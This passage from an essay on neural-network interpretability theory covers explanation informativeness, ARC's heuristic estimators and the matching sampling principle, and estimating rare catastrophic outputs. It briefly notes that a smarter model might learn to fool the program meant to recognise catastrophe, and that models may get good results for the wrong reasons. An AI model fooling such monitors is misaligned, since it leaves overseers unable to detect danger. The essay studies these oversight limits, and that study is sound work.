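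These guarantees are exceptions to the claim in the paper's title, since they are informative about arbitrarily complex functions. "Simple" also describes the set of possible functions, not the model itself. For example, a linear model's gradient is informative only to someone who knows the model is linear. A transformer with a billion 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16 billion) different functions, and none of these results covers that set.

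Günther and colleagues leave out the human recipient and regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. It isn't sufficient, because a complete list of weights leaves only one possible function but is of little use to a person. But one of their results casts doubt on whether it is necessary. Suppose an explanation says that half of a bank's applicants earn over £40,000 and that the bank approves 99% of those applicants. A reader can then predict the decisions on that half with 99% accuracy. Yet the explanation is uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, because such a tree can fit any finite set of random labels and still approve 99% of the applicants who earn over £40,000.

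The definition also leaves out causes inside the system. The two parity machines compute the same function, so learning which one you have doesn't change the Rademacher complexity.

### Explanations that only a machine can use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published AlgZoo, drops the requirement that a human understand the explanation. Its early work, such as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), proposed reasoning about neural networks with heuristic arguments, which are formal but less certain than proofs. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), such arguments could apply even when there is no compact explanation that people can understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it.

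The weights would already be such an explanation for predicting single outputs, because a machine can run them. ARC therefore asks for averages over more inputs than anyone could run, such as how often a model does something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability, 10^(−18), by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows that the events are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

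ARC's matching sampling principle generalizes this into the conjecture that every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of its weights has an explanation roughly no longer than the weights. Given the explanation, the estimator should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the average, and the estimator could copy it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context and a remainder, then asks for the average over the remainder in a randomly chosen context. The explanation is too short to list the averages for every context.

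The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it works out its answer from the network's structure. If it tries a hundred inputs and the output is always 1, it may not assume that other inputs also give 1. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, says that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. So removing "comprehensible" from the theorem has introduced another term that isn't clearly defined.

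The approach has worked for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for simple layered networks without attention. The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations and how they vary together. For networks of fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, it is provably faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of activations per layer. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions. In experiments with 256 activations per layer and a more common activation function, the algorithm was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

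Trained networks are much harder. AIcrowd, which runs a contest on these methods with ARC, calls them the ultimate goal, but the contest starts with random networks. According to the personal account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to describe a network's structure to an estimator in even one non-trivial case.

### What is lost without the human reader

An estimator's success doesn't show that anyone could comprehend the network. The algorithm estimates a random network's average output well, even though there may be little to understand about the network beyond its randomness. Likewise, a loan applicant can't learn why the bank refused them from a file that only a machine can use.

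People would also have to decide in advance what to ask. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, ARC needs a program that recognises one, and *Competing with sampling* concedes that a smarter model might learn to fool that program. A person who understood the network might notice a danger that nobody had thought to define. ARC hopes to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but the personal account says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

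An impossibility theorem about machines would also apply to people, because a machine can carry out any steps that a person can take with an explanation in a formal language. If no explanation of a given length lets a machine predict a network within t steps, none lets a person do so either. Proving such a theorem requires no assumptions about human psychology, but for a trained network it is at least as hard as proving the human version.

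It also matters whether an explanation doesn't exist or just can't be found. According to the personal account, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond the program's outputs. If someone scrambled a short program this way and stored the result in a network's weights, the original program would still explain the network's outputs. The claim that no short explanation exists would therefore be false, even though nobody could recover the program from the weights. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms.
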